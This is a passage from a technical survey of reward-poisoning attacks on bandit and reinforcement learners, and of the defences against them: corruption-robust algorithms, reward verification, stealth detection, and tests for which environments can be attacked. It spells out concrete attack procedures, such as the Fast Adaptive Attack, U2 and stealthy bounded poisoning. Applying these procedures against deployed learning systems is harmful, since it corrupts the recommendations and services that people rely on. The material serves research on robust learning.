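1. In each round the learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Any leftover probability goes to layer 1.
2. Among the arms still active in that layer, the learner pulls the one with the fewest pulls there and records the reward in that layer only.
3. If the layer's averages now show that an arm is worse than another by more than the margin of error, the learner drops it from that layer and from every faster one.
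4. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner pulls an arm from the fastest layer that still has some.

Layer 1 gets at least half of the rounds and settles on an arm quickly, perhaps the wrong one. If C is 1,000, layer 10 comes up once in 1,024 rounds and receives about one unit of corruption, so its eliminations are reliable, and they override those of the nine faster layers. The price is delay. Layer 10 takes about a thousand rounds to gain one observation, and in the meantime the faster layers may keep pulling a bad arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most on the order of

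Σ [ K · C · log(KT/δ) + log T ] / Δ(a) · log(KT/δ), summed over every arm a except the best.

### Reducing the cost of corruption

This bound multiplies the total corruption C by the number of arms K and by the sum of 1/Δ over the suboptimal arms, where Δ is an arm's gap from the best arm. With ten arms and gaps of 0.1, each unit of corruption adds 900 units of regret to the bound, before logarithmic factors. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduces the 900 to 10.

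Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. Within an epoch it pulls each arm about 1/gap² times, using the gap it estimated in the previous epoch. An arm that looked 0.5 worse than the best therefore gets a hundredth as many pulls as one that looked 0.05 worse. No arm ever disappears for good, and the learner discards its old averages at the end of each epoch, so a burst of corruption soon loses its effect. The regret is at most on the order of

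K · C + Σ (log T)/Δ(a) · log( (K/δ) · log T ).

An attacker who corrupts rewards by a total of C can cause a loss on the order of C for any algorithm. Gupta and colleagues show this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the total corruption is C on average. The arms look identical during these rounds, so the learner can only guess which is better and loses about C.

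The factor K remained, and an attacker can exploit it in BARBAR by spending the whole budget to wipe out the best arm's rewards for one epoch. All the arms then look equally good, the next epoch becomes about K times as long as it should be, and the learner pulls every bad arm about C times. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removed the factor with an algorithm called BARBAT, which fixes the length of each epoch in advance and gives all the spare pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch.

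The table compares the expected regret of these algorithms for large T, leaving out constants. It includes a 2021 algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin, which has a slightly better bound than BARBAT but has to solve an optimisation problem in every round.

| Algorithm | Regret due to corruption | Regret without corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination, 2018 | K · C · (log T)² · Σ 1/Δ | (log T)² · Σ 1/Δ |
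| BARBAR, 2019 | K · C | (log T)² · Σ 1/Δ |
| Zimmert and Seldin, 2021 | C | log T · Σ 1/Δ |
| BARBAT, 2025 | C | (log T)² · Σ 1/Δ |

*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm, SAMBA, that avoids the optimisation and still has regret on the order of log T + C. This matches the lower bound, so the problem is essentially solved for this kind of attacker.

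### Why hijacking is still cheap

In the earlier example, the target arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and a rival has 0.6. An attacker who subtracts 0.2 on each of the rival's 1,000 pulls changes the rewards by only 200 in total, yet the learner loses about 100,000 over a million rounds. A regret bound on the order of C seems to rule out a loss this large.

If the attacker has to choose its corruption before the learner draws an arm, it doesn't know when the learner will pull the rival arm, so it has to lower that arm's reward in every round. C is then 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,000, which is more than the learner loses, so there is no longer a contradiction.

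The robust algorithms need the attacker to commit before seeing which arm the learner pulls, and they also need corruption to be counted as the largest change over all arms. If the attacker committed in advance but only changes to the pulled arm counted, the total would again be 200, because nearly all the false rewards would fall in rounds when the learner pulled the target, so they wouldn't count. If the attacker saw the arm first, the total would also be 200 even when counting the largest change over all arms, because the attacker would alter only the arm just pulled.

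BARBAR's proof fails if the attacker can see which arm the learner pulls before choosing how to corrupt the reward. Suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds, the learner pulls the rival arm in a random 1,000 of them, and the attacker can change rewards by a total of 200 units. If the attacker must commit before each pull, about 99% of the corruption falls on rounds when the learner pulls another arm, so about 2 units affect the rewards observed from the rival arm and lower their average by 0.002. An attacker who waits for each pull can apply all 200 units to those 1,000 rewards and lower the average by 0.2.

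The learner's randomness is essential here. UCB picks its arm by a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the rule and the history can predict the next arm, and having to choose the corruption before the learner picks an arm does not limit the attacker.

Which model is realistic depends on how the attacker gets in. A bot has to search before it knows which ad will appear, so every visit uses up budget, even if the wrong ad appears. To make the rival in the example look worse than the target, bots that always click on the target and never on the rival would have to supply about 9% of all traffic, or 90,000 visits in a million. Someone who edits the click records afterward needs only the 200. Fake reviewers who can rate any restaurant without waiting for the app to recommend it don't fit the robust model either.

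Experiments with a trained learner show a similar gap. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests a neural network that learns each new bandit problem from its record of pulls and rewards, without changing its weights. A version trained against attackers that don't react to the learner had an average regret of 14.1 against such attackers, but 44.6 against adaptive attackers, which do. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret against them to 21.5. Without any attack, that version's regret was 16.7, compared with 12.1 for a network without such training, though the difference could be due to chance because there were only ten repetitions.

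According to the 2026 paper *Beyond Reward Suppression*, work on robust algorithms still typically assumes a weaker attacker than work on attacks does.

### How much corruption the learner allows for

A regret bound on the order of C is useful only if C is small relative to the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the bound is tolerable if C is 1,000 but worthless if C is 200,000.

A margin of C/n also lets a learner resist an attacker who sees every pull, because it covers C units of corruption no matter when the attacker decides on them. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) studies an attacker who sees both the arm and the noise in its reward. Like the papers on hijacking, it counts only changes to the reward of the arm pulled. Its algorithms still have regret guarantees, though the bounds include a term of at least order C · log T. To hijack such a learner,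 an attacker has to use more corruption than the learner was designed to tolerate.

A large allowance for corruption increases regret even when nobody is attacking. A learner that allows for C = 1,000 can't rule out an arm with a gap of 0.1 until C/n falls below 0.1, which takes 10,000 pulls and adds 1,000 to its regret. UCB would have dropped the arm far sooner, which is why an attacker needs so little corruption to hijack it. A learner with low regret in the absence of attacks tolerates little corruption. If that regret grows more slowly than T, an attacker whose budget also grows more slowly than T can still exceed the amount the learner tolerates.

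### Exp3 and its robust version

Ma and Zhou's attack on adversarial bandits illustrates the point. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* the learner receives losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so low numbers are good. The attacker fixes a rule in advance. Every other arm always shows the maximum loss of 1, and the target's loss in round t never shows as more than

1 − t^(α + ε − 1),

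where the learner's regret grows like T^α and the attacker chooses ε. For Exp3, α is 1/2, and ε = 1/4 keeps the cost lowest. The ceiling is then 0.90 in round 10,000 and 0.97 in round one million. The target looks only slightly better than the rest, and by less and less, but the difference shrinks slowly enough for a no-regret learner to find it.

Ma and Zhou tested this attack on the hardest case for the attacker. There are two arms, and the target arm's true loss is 1 in every round while the other arm's is 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target arm 0.8% of the time without the attack and 92.4% of the time with it.

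They then attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that Yang and colleagues designed in 2020 to withstand an attacker with a known budget.

| Learner | Budget it allowed for | Total change the attacker made | Rounds in which it chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | None | 114,000 | 92.4% |
| ExpRb | T^0.5 = 1,000 | 140,000 | 89.7% |
| ExpRb | T^0.7 ≈ 16,000 | 362,000 | 66.5% |
| ExpRb | T^0.9 ≈ 251,000 | 515,000 | 50.7% |

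In every row, the attacker used far more corruption than ExpRb was set to tolerate, so the results don't contradict its guarantee. Setting ExpRb to tolerate more corruption made the attack less effective and increased the amount of corruption it used. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because a learner that chose between the two arms uniformly at random would also choose the target half the time. With a tolerance of T^0.9, the bound on ExpRb's regret is several million, ignoring constants, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of one million over a million rounds.

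Ma and Zhou also noticed that low regret may be the wrong goal. If two products are equally popular, a seller who tricks the site into always showing one of them causes no regret. If the products differ slightly, the regret can still be small. With a million rounds and a gap of 0.001, always showing the worse product causes a regret of only 1,000, which is within Exp3's normal range. A defence that restores low regret can therefore fail to stop this seller's attack.

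### Checking some of the rewards

The other defences avoid the limits on regret by giving the learner extra help or an easier goal. Rangi and colleagues let the learner verify rewards through a secure channel or an audit. About log T checks restore its normal regret, however much the attacker corrupts the rewards, and no learner can achieve regret on the order of log T with fewer.

The simplest method from Rangi and colleagues explores with verified rewards until one arm is clearly best, then commits to it. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and a gap of Δ = 0.1, this takes about (log T)/Δ² ≈ 1,400 checks per arm, ignoring constants. Once the learner commits, the attacker can falsify every reward without changing the learner's choice. If two arms have very similar mean rewards, exploration may not finish before the run ends, so they also designed a version based on UCB.

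When the learner is limited to B checks, no algorithm can always recover fully if B grows more slowly than T and the attacker's budget is unlimited. Presumably this is because B checks can estimate an average only to within about 1/√B, and choosing an arm that is worse by that much in every round adds about T/√B to the regret. Secure-BARBAR, a version of Gupta and colleagues' algorithm with checks, has regret on the order of the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, T/√B is 10,000. The proof again requires an attacker who commits before seeing the arm, and Rangi and colleagues left open whether a limited number of checks can work against one who doesn't.

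### Never being quite sure

In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, an expanded version of the paper on attacking UCB, Zuo (2020) aims for a high competitive ratio instead of sublinear regret. This ratio is the learner's total reward divided by what the best arm would have earned. Zuo's two algorithms bring it as close to 1 as the designer likes, provided that the attacker's total corruption grows more slowly than T.

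One idea behind these algorithms is the quantal response, a model of imperfect human choice in which people usually take the better option but sometimes don't, especially when the options are close. A softmax learner behaves this way. Suppose it picks each arm with probability proportional to e^(average/0.05), and the attacker lowers the rewards of the 0.6 arm so that they appear to average 0.4, below the target arm's 0.5. The learner still picks the 0.6 arm 12% of the time. The attacker has to lower the reward by 0.2 on each of those pulls, which adds up to about 24,000 over a million rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

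Without an attacker, the same learner would pick the worse arm 12% of the time and earn 98% of the maximum. A news site may find that loss acceptable, but it never tapers off, and ordinary bandit algorithms are designed to avoid such lasting losses.

### Detecting the attack

A learner can also look for signs of tampering. Wang, Wang and Wang (*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2024) use the fact that an arm's uncorrupted rewards all come from one distribution. After every pull, the learner draws a band extending β(n) on either side of the arm's average, where β is the same kind of confidence bound that Jun and colleagues' attacker used. If an arm's bands ever have no point in common, the learner raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

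With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, β is 0.33 after one pull and 0.14 after ten. If the rival arm's first reward is 0.60, its band runs from 0.27 to 0.93. If an attacker has driven the average down to 0 by the tenth pull, the new band runs from −0.14 to 0.14 and does not overlap the first. In simulations, the test easily detected the existing attacks on UCB and epsilon-greedy.

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that lowers an arm's average only as far as the test allows. Whether it can work against UCB or epsilon-greedy depends on the arm's first reward. If that reward is above the target's mean by more than β(1), the attacker can't bring the arm's average below the target's without being detected. In the example, with the target's mean at 0.5, the first reward would have to exceed 0.83. If the noise is Gaussian, the first reward exceeds that threshold about 95% of the time for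 an arm with a mean of 1.0, but only about 1% of the time for an arm with a mean of 0.6. The test therefore protects the learner well when the target is much worse than the best arm, but hardly at all when the two are close. For some other algorithms, especially ones that choose at random, Wang and colleagues constructed stealthy attacks that almost always succeed.

The test looks for changes in an arm's rewards, so it also misses attacks that falsify them consistently. When rewards have a known minimum, as clicks do, an attacker can report 0 for every pull of every rival arm from the first round, and no rival's rewards will appear to change. Real changes in readers' tastes could also trigger a false alarm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learner might restart its estimates after an alarm, but they leave the choice of response to others.

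## Steering Q-learning by altering its rewards

In Q-learning, small false rewards can add up over many steps. Zhang and colleagues, the team with the chatbot example, worked out how large the reward changes must be to make a Q-learner adopt a bad policy.

Their attacker knows the environment and sees the learner's Q-table at every step. After each action, it adds a number it chooses between −Δ and Δ to the reward. Each change is capped but the total doesn't matter, whereas most of the bandit attackers could make any single change as large as they liked and tried to keep the total small. The attacker has a target policy, which may cover only some of the states, and succeeds if the Q-table favours the target actions in all but a finite number of steps.

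### How far the Q-values can move

If the attacker adds Δ to every reward, the total discounted reward from any state rises by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ),

which is ten times Δ when γ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues proved that no other series of changes can push the values further in the long run. If Q* is the true Q-function, the poisoned values eventually satisfy

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ).

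The proof compares the learner with two imaginary learners that start from the same table and make the same moves. One always receives the honest reward plus Δ, and the other always receives the honest reward minus Δ. In the Q-learning update, a higher reward or a higher next value can only raise the new entry, so the real learner's entries always stay between those of the other two. Each imaginary learner faces a fixed reward function, so the usual convergence theorem applies to it, and its table settles at one of the two limits above. (The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, with a learning rate that shrinks in a suitable way.)

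### When an attack can succeed

The attacker can lower the better action's Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other's by at most the same amount, so it can't reverse their order if the gap is more than 2Δ/(1 − γ). This limit gives two thresholds for safety, and a separate construction gives a threshold for attack.

- Δ₁ is (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap, in any state, between the best action and the second best. If Δ is below Δ₁, the learner eventually finds the best policy despite the attack.
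- Δ₂ is (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap, in any state, between the best action and the target action. If Δ is below Δ₂, the learner eventually rejects the target action in at least one state, so the target policy fails, although the learner may still make other mistakes.
- Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/2 times that same largest gap. If Δ is above Δ₃, an attack exists.

For the last threshold, the attacker designs a false Q-table by raising the value of each target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowering the values of competing actions by the same amount, then computes the rewards that would produce this table. By the Bellman equation, the reward for an action equals its Q-value minus γ times the expected best value in the next state. The Q-value changes by at most Δ/(1 + γ) and the discounted next-state value by at most γΔ/(1 + γ), so no reward changes by more than Δ.

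Suppose the learner has a real choice in only one state, γ is 0.9, and the best action in that state is worth 1 more than the target action. Then Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.1/2 = 0.05, and Δ₃ is 1.9/2 = 0.95. An attack is impossible below 0.05 and possible above 0.95, but these bounds don't determine whether one is possible in between.

The outcome in that range depends on where the two actions lead. If each leads into its own very long corridor, the attacker can lower every reward in one corridor and raise every reward in the other. Each value then moves by almost 10Δ, so a cap just above 0.05 is enough. Suppose instead that the best action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while the target action gives no reward and leaves the learner where it is. The learner can still collect the 10 one step later, so the target action is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the gap is again 1. The attacker can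 cut the 10 to 10 − Δ and add a reward of Δ for every step the learner stays, which makes staying forever worth 10Δ. Staying is better only if 10Δ exceeds 10 − Δ, so the cap has to be above about 0.91. For linear MDPs, whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises exactly which environments an attacker can poison.

### Fixed false rewards and the Fast Adaptive Attack

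The attack behind Δ₃ is non-adaptive, meaning that the false reward depends only on the state and the action, not on what the learner has learned so far. The learner therefore does ordinary Q-learning in an environment with false rewards.

The attacker may have to wait a long time for the learner to reach a state where it can teach the behavior it wants. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the learner starts next to a goal at the right-hand end of a chain of states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall in the leftmost state and move right everywhere else. But a learner that moves right everywhere else hardly ever reaches the leftmost state. If it explores in 10% of steps, it moves left with probability 0.05 and right with probability 0.95, so each extra state multiplies the expected wait by about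 19.

The Fast Adaptive Attack avoids this wait by watching the Q-table and leading the learner to where the attacker needs it.

1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, farthest first.
2. It picks the first one in which the learner doesn't yet prefer the target action, and works out the quickest route there that keeps the target actions already taught.
3. Whenever the learner takes a step along this route, the attacker raises the reward just enough to make that action's Q-value the highest in its state. Whenever the learner takes a different step, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put that action below the desired one.
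4. Once the learner arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action in the same way and moves on to the next state.

The order matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to move right in the second state from the left, the learner would have trouble reaching the leftmost state.

On the five-state chain, Δ₂ is 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132. Zhang and colleagues measured each attack by the number of steps in which the Q-table did not yet match the target policy. With a cap of 0.2, the non-adaptive attack averaged 9,430 such steps out of 100,000. The Fast Adaptive Attack, with a cap of 1, had 30. The higher cap doesn't explain the difference, because even the best non-adaptive attacks they found improved only slightly as the cap rose. They then tried chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with a cap of 2. The number of mismatched steps grew exponentially with the number of states for the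 best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive attack.

The Fast Adaptive Attack needs a larger cap to work this quickly. Its guarantee assumes that it never has to change a reward by more than the cap Δ, and on the five-state chain this required a cap of about 1, as much as the reward for reaching the goal. With a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. Both still worked even though 0.1 is below Δ₃, so a cap above Δ₃ is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. The learners in these experiments had a learning rate of 0.9, so a single false reward could almost overwrite a table entry. To raise an entry by 0.27, the attacker has to add 0.3 to the reward at that rate, but 2.7 at a learning rate of 0.1.

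The guarantee also requires few target states. A target action may send the learner away from the next target, and then only random exploration brings it back. Each additional target state multiplies part of the worst-case bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate, a factor of 20 with two actions and 10% exploration. The linear growth on the chains suggests this bound is too high.

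An attacker can also learn its strategy, as the attackers of the simulated robots did. Because this victim is still learning, the state in the attacker's decision problem has to include the victim's Q-table. Zhang and colleagues first trained such an attacker from scratch with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, but it never taught the victim all the target actions. Starting the training from the hand-made Fast Adaptive Attack worked better than either method alone. On one task in a ten-by-ten grid, the combined method needed about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the Fast Adaptive Attack.

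### Unknown learners in unknown environments

In the example with the reward of 10, an attacker with a cap of 0.91 has to add to the learner's reward every time it stays, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of steps. An attacker can keep the total smaller by leaving the target action's rewards unchanged, as in the oracle attack on bandits. It must then cut the reward for ending the episode by more than 10, because staying forever earns nothing, but a no-regret learner ends the episode less and less often, so the attacker makes this cut less and less often.

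*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proved that if rewards are unbounded, an attacker can impose any target policy on any order-optimal learner with a total change on the order of √T. When rewards are bounded, changing them alone can't guarantee success, but an attacker who also replaces the learner's actions can still succeed with a total change of the same order.

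The attacker needs to know the environment to compute the smallest sufficient cut for each action. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the U2 attack, designed for an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. U2 targets a series of learners that tackle the same task one after another, such as personal assistants that each adapt to their own user.

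1. The attacker replaces every reward of the first few learners with the toss of a fair coin, 0 or 1. All policies are now equally good, but a learner that neglected some action couldn't have ruled out that it was slightly better. A learner that reliably finds good policies therefore has to try everything.
2. The attacker records the true rewards and transitions that these learners produce, and works out which environments are consistent with the data.
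3. When the range is narrow enough, the attacker chooses cuts that would make the target policy the best in every one of those environments.
4. It applies these cuts to all the remaining learners.

The exploration phase has a high attack cost because the attacker falsifies every reward, but it needs only on the order of log L of the L learners. Rakhsha and colleagues measure the average attack cost per step, including a fixed penalty for each step in which a learner departs from the target. This average goes to zero as the number of learners and the length of each run increase, and in the second phase it can come arbitrarily close to the cost of the best white-box attack. The attack exploits the learners' efficiency twice, first to map the environment and then to make them settle on the target. It requires learners that can be used only for exploration, which an attacker facing a single learner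 doesn't have.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Step 3 of U2 requires a separate calculation for every pair of state and action, which is impossible when the states are continuous. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a much simpler rule. In state s, after action a, the attacker subtracts

Δ · d(a, target action in s),

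where d is the distance between the two actions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the learner picks from a short list of actions, d is 0 for the target and 1 for everything else. If it picks motor commands, the penalty rises steadily with the distance, so the learner can tell when it is getting closer. The attacker needs only a copy of the target policy. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but the penalty depends only on the state and action, so it is non-adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

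They tested it on standard control tasks with several learning algorithms. Some target policies were random, and others were medium or expert policies saved from ordinary training. The table gives the average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions during training.

| Task | Target policy | Δ | Distance, no attack | Distance, attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
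| Acrobot | Random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CartPole | Expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper | Random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Walker2d | Random | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

The learners clearly moved towards the targets, but sometimes this took large changes to the rewards. In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole, the average change was larger than the unaltered reward of 1 per step. On Walker2d, the learner was still a third of the maximum distance from the medium policy even with a change of 9.9 per step.

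Xu and Singh also gave the attacker a fixed budget for altering rewards. Once the budget ran out, the learner received the true rewards. Unless the budget was too small, the learner was slow to return to the behavior those rewards favored, because it seldom tried the actions it had learned to avoid. A rival attack that also raised the rewards for target actions did worse with the same budget. It used some of the budget at every step and ran out early, and the true rewards then conflicted with what the learner had learned from the attack.

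*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) presents an earlier attack on deep reinforcement learning, which requires knowledge of the learning algorithm and works only on on-policy learners. In one comparison on a simulated swimmer, Xu and Singh's attack was about as effective and ran about 50 times faster.

### Wider gaps between actions

Δ₁ grows with the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, so Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards that keep the values of good and bad actions far apart. With γ = 0.9, an attacker who can change each reward by at most 0.01 can only alter how the learner ranks actions whose values differ by less than 0.2.

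The advice is hard to follow. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, but this helps only if the attacker's cap stays the same. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the users could double its changes too. Where rewards come from clicks, the designer can't choose the gaps. Farsighted learners are also harder to protect. For a gap of 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers Δ₁ from 0.05 to 0.005.

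### Planning for the worst reward function

A learner that suspects poisoning can try to infer which true rewards could have produced the ones it sees. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by at least ε. Such an attack leaves a trace because it lowers other policies only as far as necessary, so the ones it had to lower end up exactly ε behind the target.

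A single-state example shows how the defence uses this. Suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the target is B, and ε is 0.1. The smallest change (measured by the sum of squares) lowers A to 0.5 and raises B to 0.6. A now trails B by exactly 0.1 and C trails B by 0.4, so the learner treats A's reward, but not C's, as possibly altered. The true rewards could then be 0.5 + x for A and 0.6 − x for B, for any x from zero up. Always choosing B could therefore give an arbitrarily low reward. Choosing A and B with equal probability gives an average of 0.55 whatever x is, and no other choice has a better worst case.

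In general, the defence finds its policy by solving a linear program, and the policy's true score is never lower than its score on the poisoned rewards. On a four-state chain, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42 and the defence's policy scored 0.03.

The defence depends on a good guess at ε. If the learner in the example assumes a margin of at most 0.05, it detects no attack and chooses B. If it allows for a margin of 0.1 but the rewards are unaltered, B's true reward is 0.6 and the learner needlessly gives up 0.05. An attacker who knows the learner's guess can defeat the defence by altering the rewards slightly more to create a larger margin. Banihashem and colleagues also assume that the learner has the complete poisoned reward function and knows the transitions. Random noise added after the attack blurs the exact ties that the method looks for, and it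 weakened the defence in their tests.

### Learning from partly corrupted rewards

Other defences assume a limit on how many rewards the attacker can reach, but nothing about its goal. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, proved that an attacker who controls even a small fraction of the rewards can make the error of ordinary Q-learning arbitrarily large. This doesn't conflict with the limit of Δ/(1 − γ), because their attacker can change a reward by any amount.

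*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) considers an attacker who, with probability ε at each step, can replace the reward with any number. The learner keeps every reward it has received for each state-action pair. It uses half of them to set upper and lower cut-offs, then averages the other half after trimming the extremes. If the average is implausibly large for the amount of data, the learner uses 0 instead. The Q-learning update uses this estimate in place of the latest reward.

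Some error is unavoidable. Suppose ε is 1% and an action's recorded reward is 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. These rewards could be genuine, with a mean of 0.1, or the true reward could always be 0, with every 10 forged by the attacker. The data look the same in both cases. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.1 at every step changes the value by 1, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Maity and Mitra proved that no method can reduce the error below the order of σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ is the noise level of the rewards. If uncorrupted rewards have no noise, this error can be avoided, because more than half of the recorded rewards are exactly right and their median gives the true reward.

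Their 2025 guarantee was worse than this limit by a factor of 1/λ, where λ is the share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removed this factor by collecting a large batch of data before each update of the table. The new algorithm also tolerates false reports of the next state. They tested it with 100 states and 40 actions, where 1/λ is at least 4,000. No average reward was above 10 without the attack, and replacing 0.1% of the rewards with −1,000,000 lowered the average by about 1,000. Ordinary Q-learning failed badly, while the new algorithm settled near the true values.

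These results depend on the coin toss. An attacker who could choose when to act might concentrate all its changes on one rarely visited state-action pair and falsify every reward there. The attacks described earlier do something similar, since they alter every reward that follows a departure from the target policy.

Other results assume a limit on the attacker's total change, C, as in the work on robust bandits. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), the best achievable regret over K episodes is on the order of √K + C, where C includes changes to both rewards and transitions. Rangi and colleagues' attack causes far more regret with a total change of only √T, but the two results are consistent because they count the attacker's changes differently, as in the bandit case.

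*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) improves on √K when the best action is clearly better than the rest. If the learner sees the losses of all actions after each episode, its regret is at most on the order of U + √(UC), plus smaller terms, with

U = H²S²A · (log T)² / Δmin,

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of episodes and Δmin the smallest gap between a best action and any other. This regret counts losses as the learner receives them, so the regret on the honest losses can still include a term of order C. U grows very slowly with T, but it starts out enormous. For 20 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a million episodes, it is about 300 million, ignoring constants, while the learner can't lose more than 10 million in total if each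 step costs at most 1.

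## A test for which environments can be poisoned cheaply

Reward attacks on ordinary bandits require little total change to the rewards because the attacker can lower the learner's estimate of one arm without changing its estimates of the others. In some environments the attacker can't do this, and enforcing a particular target would take a total change proportional to T, even against a learner with no special defences. Such an environment is called intrinsically robust with respect to that target. Researchers have found ways to test in advance whether an environment has this property.

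### Articles that share their parameters

The first test, from *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021), covers linear bandits. The mean reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the contextual bandits that Garcelon and colleagues attacked. But here the features describe the arms, and all the arms share one set of weights, called parameters, which the learner has to estimate.

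Suppose a news site scores its articles for sport and politics. Article A has features (1, 0), article B has (0, 1), and article C, a short item that touches on both, has (0.4, 0.4). The true parameters are 0.8 for sport and 0.6 for politics, so readers click on A with probability 0.8, on B with probability 0.6, and on C with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.56. The site uses LinUCB, and the attacker wants it to show C.

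If the attack works, the site shows C in nearly every round, which is too often for the attacker to keep changing C's clicks. The site therefore learns C's true click rate of 0.56. In a linear model, the parameters for sport and politics must then add up to 0.56/0.4 = 1.4, so at least one of them is 0.7 or more, and A or B looks better than C. The best the attacker can do is make both parameters look like 0.7, which still leaves C behind by 0.14. If the attacker deletes clicks on A to make sport look unpopular, LinUCB raises its estimate for politics to fit C's clicks and shows B.

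Changing C's clicks as well doesn't help. Any positive click rate for C implies a higher one for A or B, so the attacker would have to make C's average reward negative, which means changing the reward by more than 0.56 in every round.

If each article had its own feature, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the attacker could delete every click on A and B, and C would lead by 0.56. This is the ordinary bandit, which Wang and colleagues show can always be attacked.

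The general test is to find the largest ε for which some set of false parameters leaves the target arm's mean reward unchanged and puts every other arm's mean reward at least ε below it. An attack with a total change of o(T) exists if and only if this ε is positive. In the example with shared parameters, it is −0.14, so no such attack exists.

When the margin is positive, a version of the oracle attack works against any no-regret learner. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker replaces the reward with one that fits the false parameters.

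Suppose the margin isn't positive, but an attacker could still make LinUCB pull the target in nearly every round with a total change of o(T). The true rewards from those pulls would outweigh the false ones, so LinUCB would estimate the target's reward correctly. To keep choosing the target, it would also need estimates that rank every other arm below the target. Those estimates would pass the test, which contradicts the assumption that the margin isn't positive. LinUCB's exploration bonuses favour the other arms, which makes the attack even harder.

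This proof shows that LinUCB resists, but other learners may not. Wang and colleagues call an environment attackable only if an attack exists against every no-regret learner, so a single learner that resists makes it "not attackable". LinUCB resists because it uses the features. Plain UCB would treat A, B and C as separate arms, and the attack by Jun and colleagues would make it show C with a total change on the order of log T, even though the environment is "not attackable".

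Whether the attack works also depends on the target. If the attacker wants the site to show B instead, it can leave the parameter for politics at 0.6 and make the parameter for sport appear to be 0. A's apparent click rate then falls to 0 and C's to 0.24, so B leads by 0.36 and the attack works. The site loses 0.2 clicks per round, compared with 0.24 if it showed C, so an attacker who only wants to harm the site can do nearly as much damage with B, the easier target.

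The attacker doesn't need to know the parameters in advance, because the test uses only one fact about the true rewards, the target's mean. Wang and colleagues designed a two-stage attack that estimates this mean. For the first √T rounds, the attacker falsifies all the rewards to imitate an environment in which the target is best, and records the target's true rewards as the learner pulls it. The attacker then runs the test and, if the margin is positive, switches to the attack that changes the rewards less. Against LinUCB, the total change is on the order of T^(3/4), ignoring log factors. Against Robust Phase Elimination, a learner meant to withstand corruption, the first stage has to be shorter and the total is on the order of T^(4/5). That learner's guarantee covers only corruption well below √T, so the attack doesn't contradict it.

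### Routes and ranked lists

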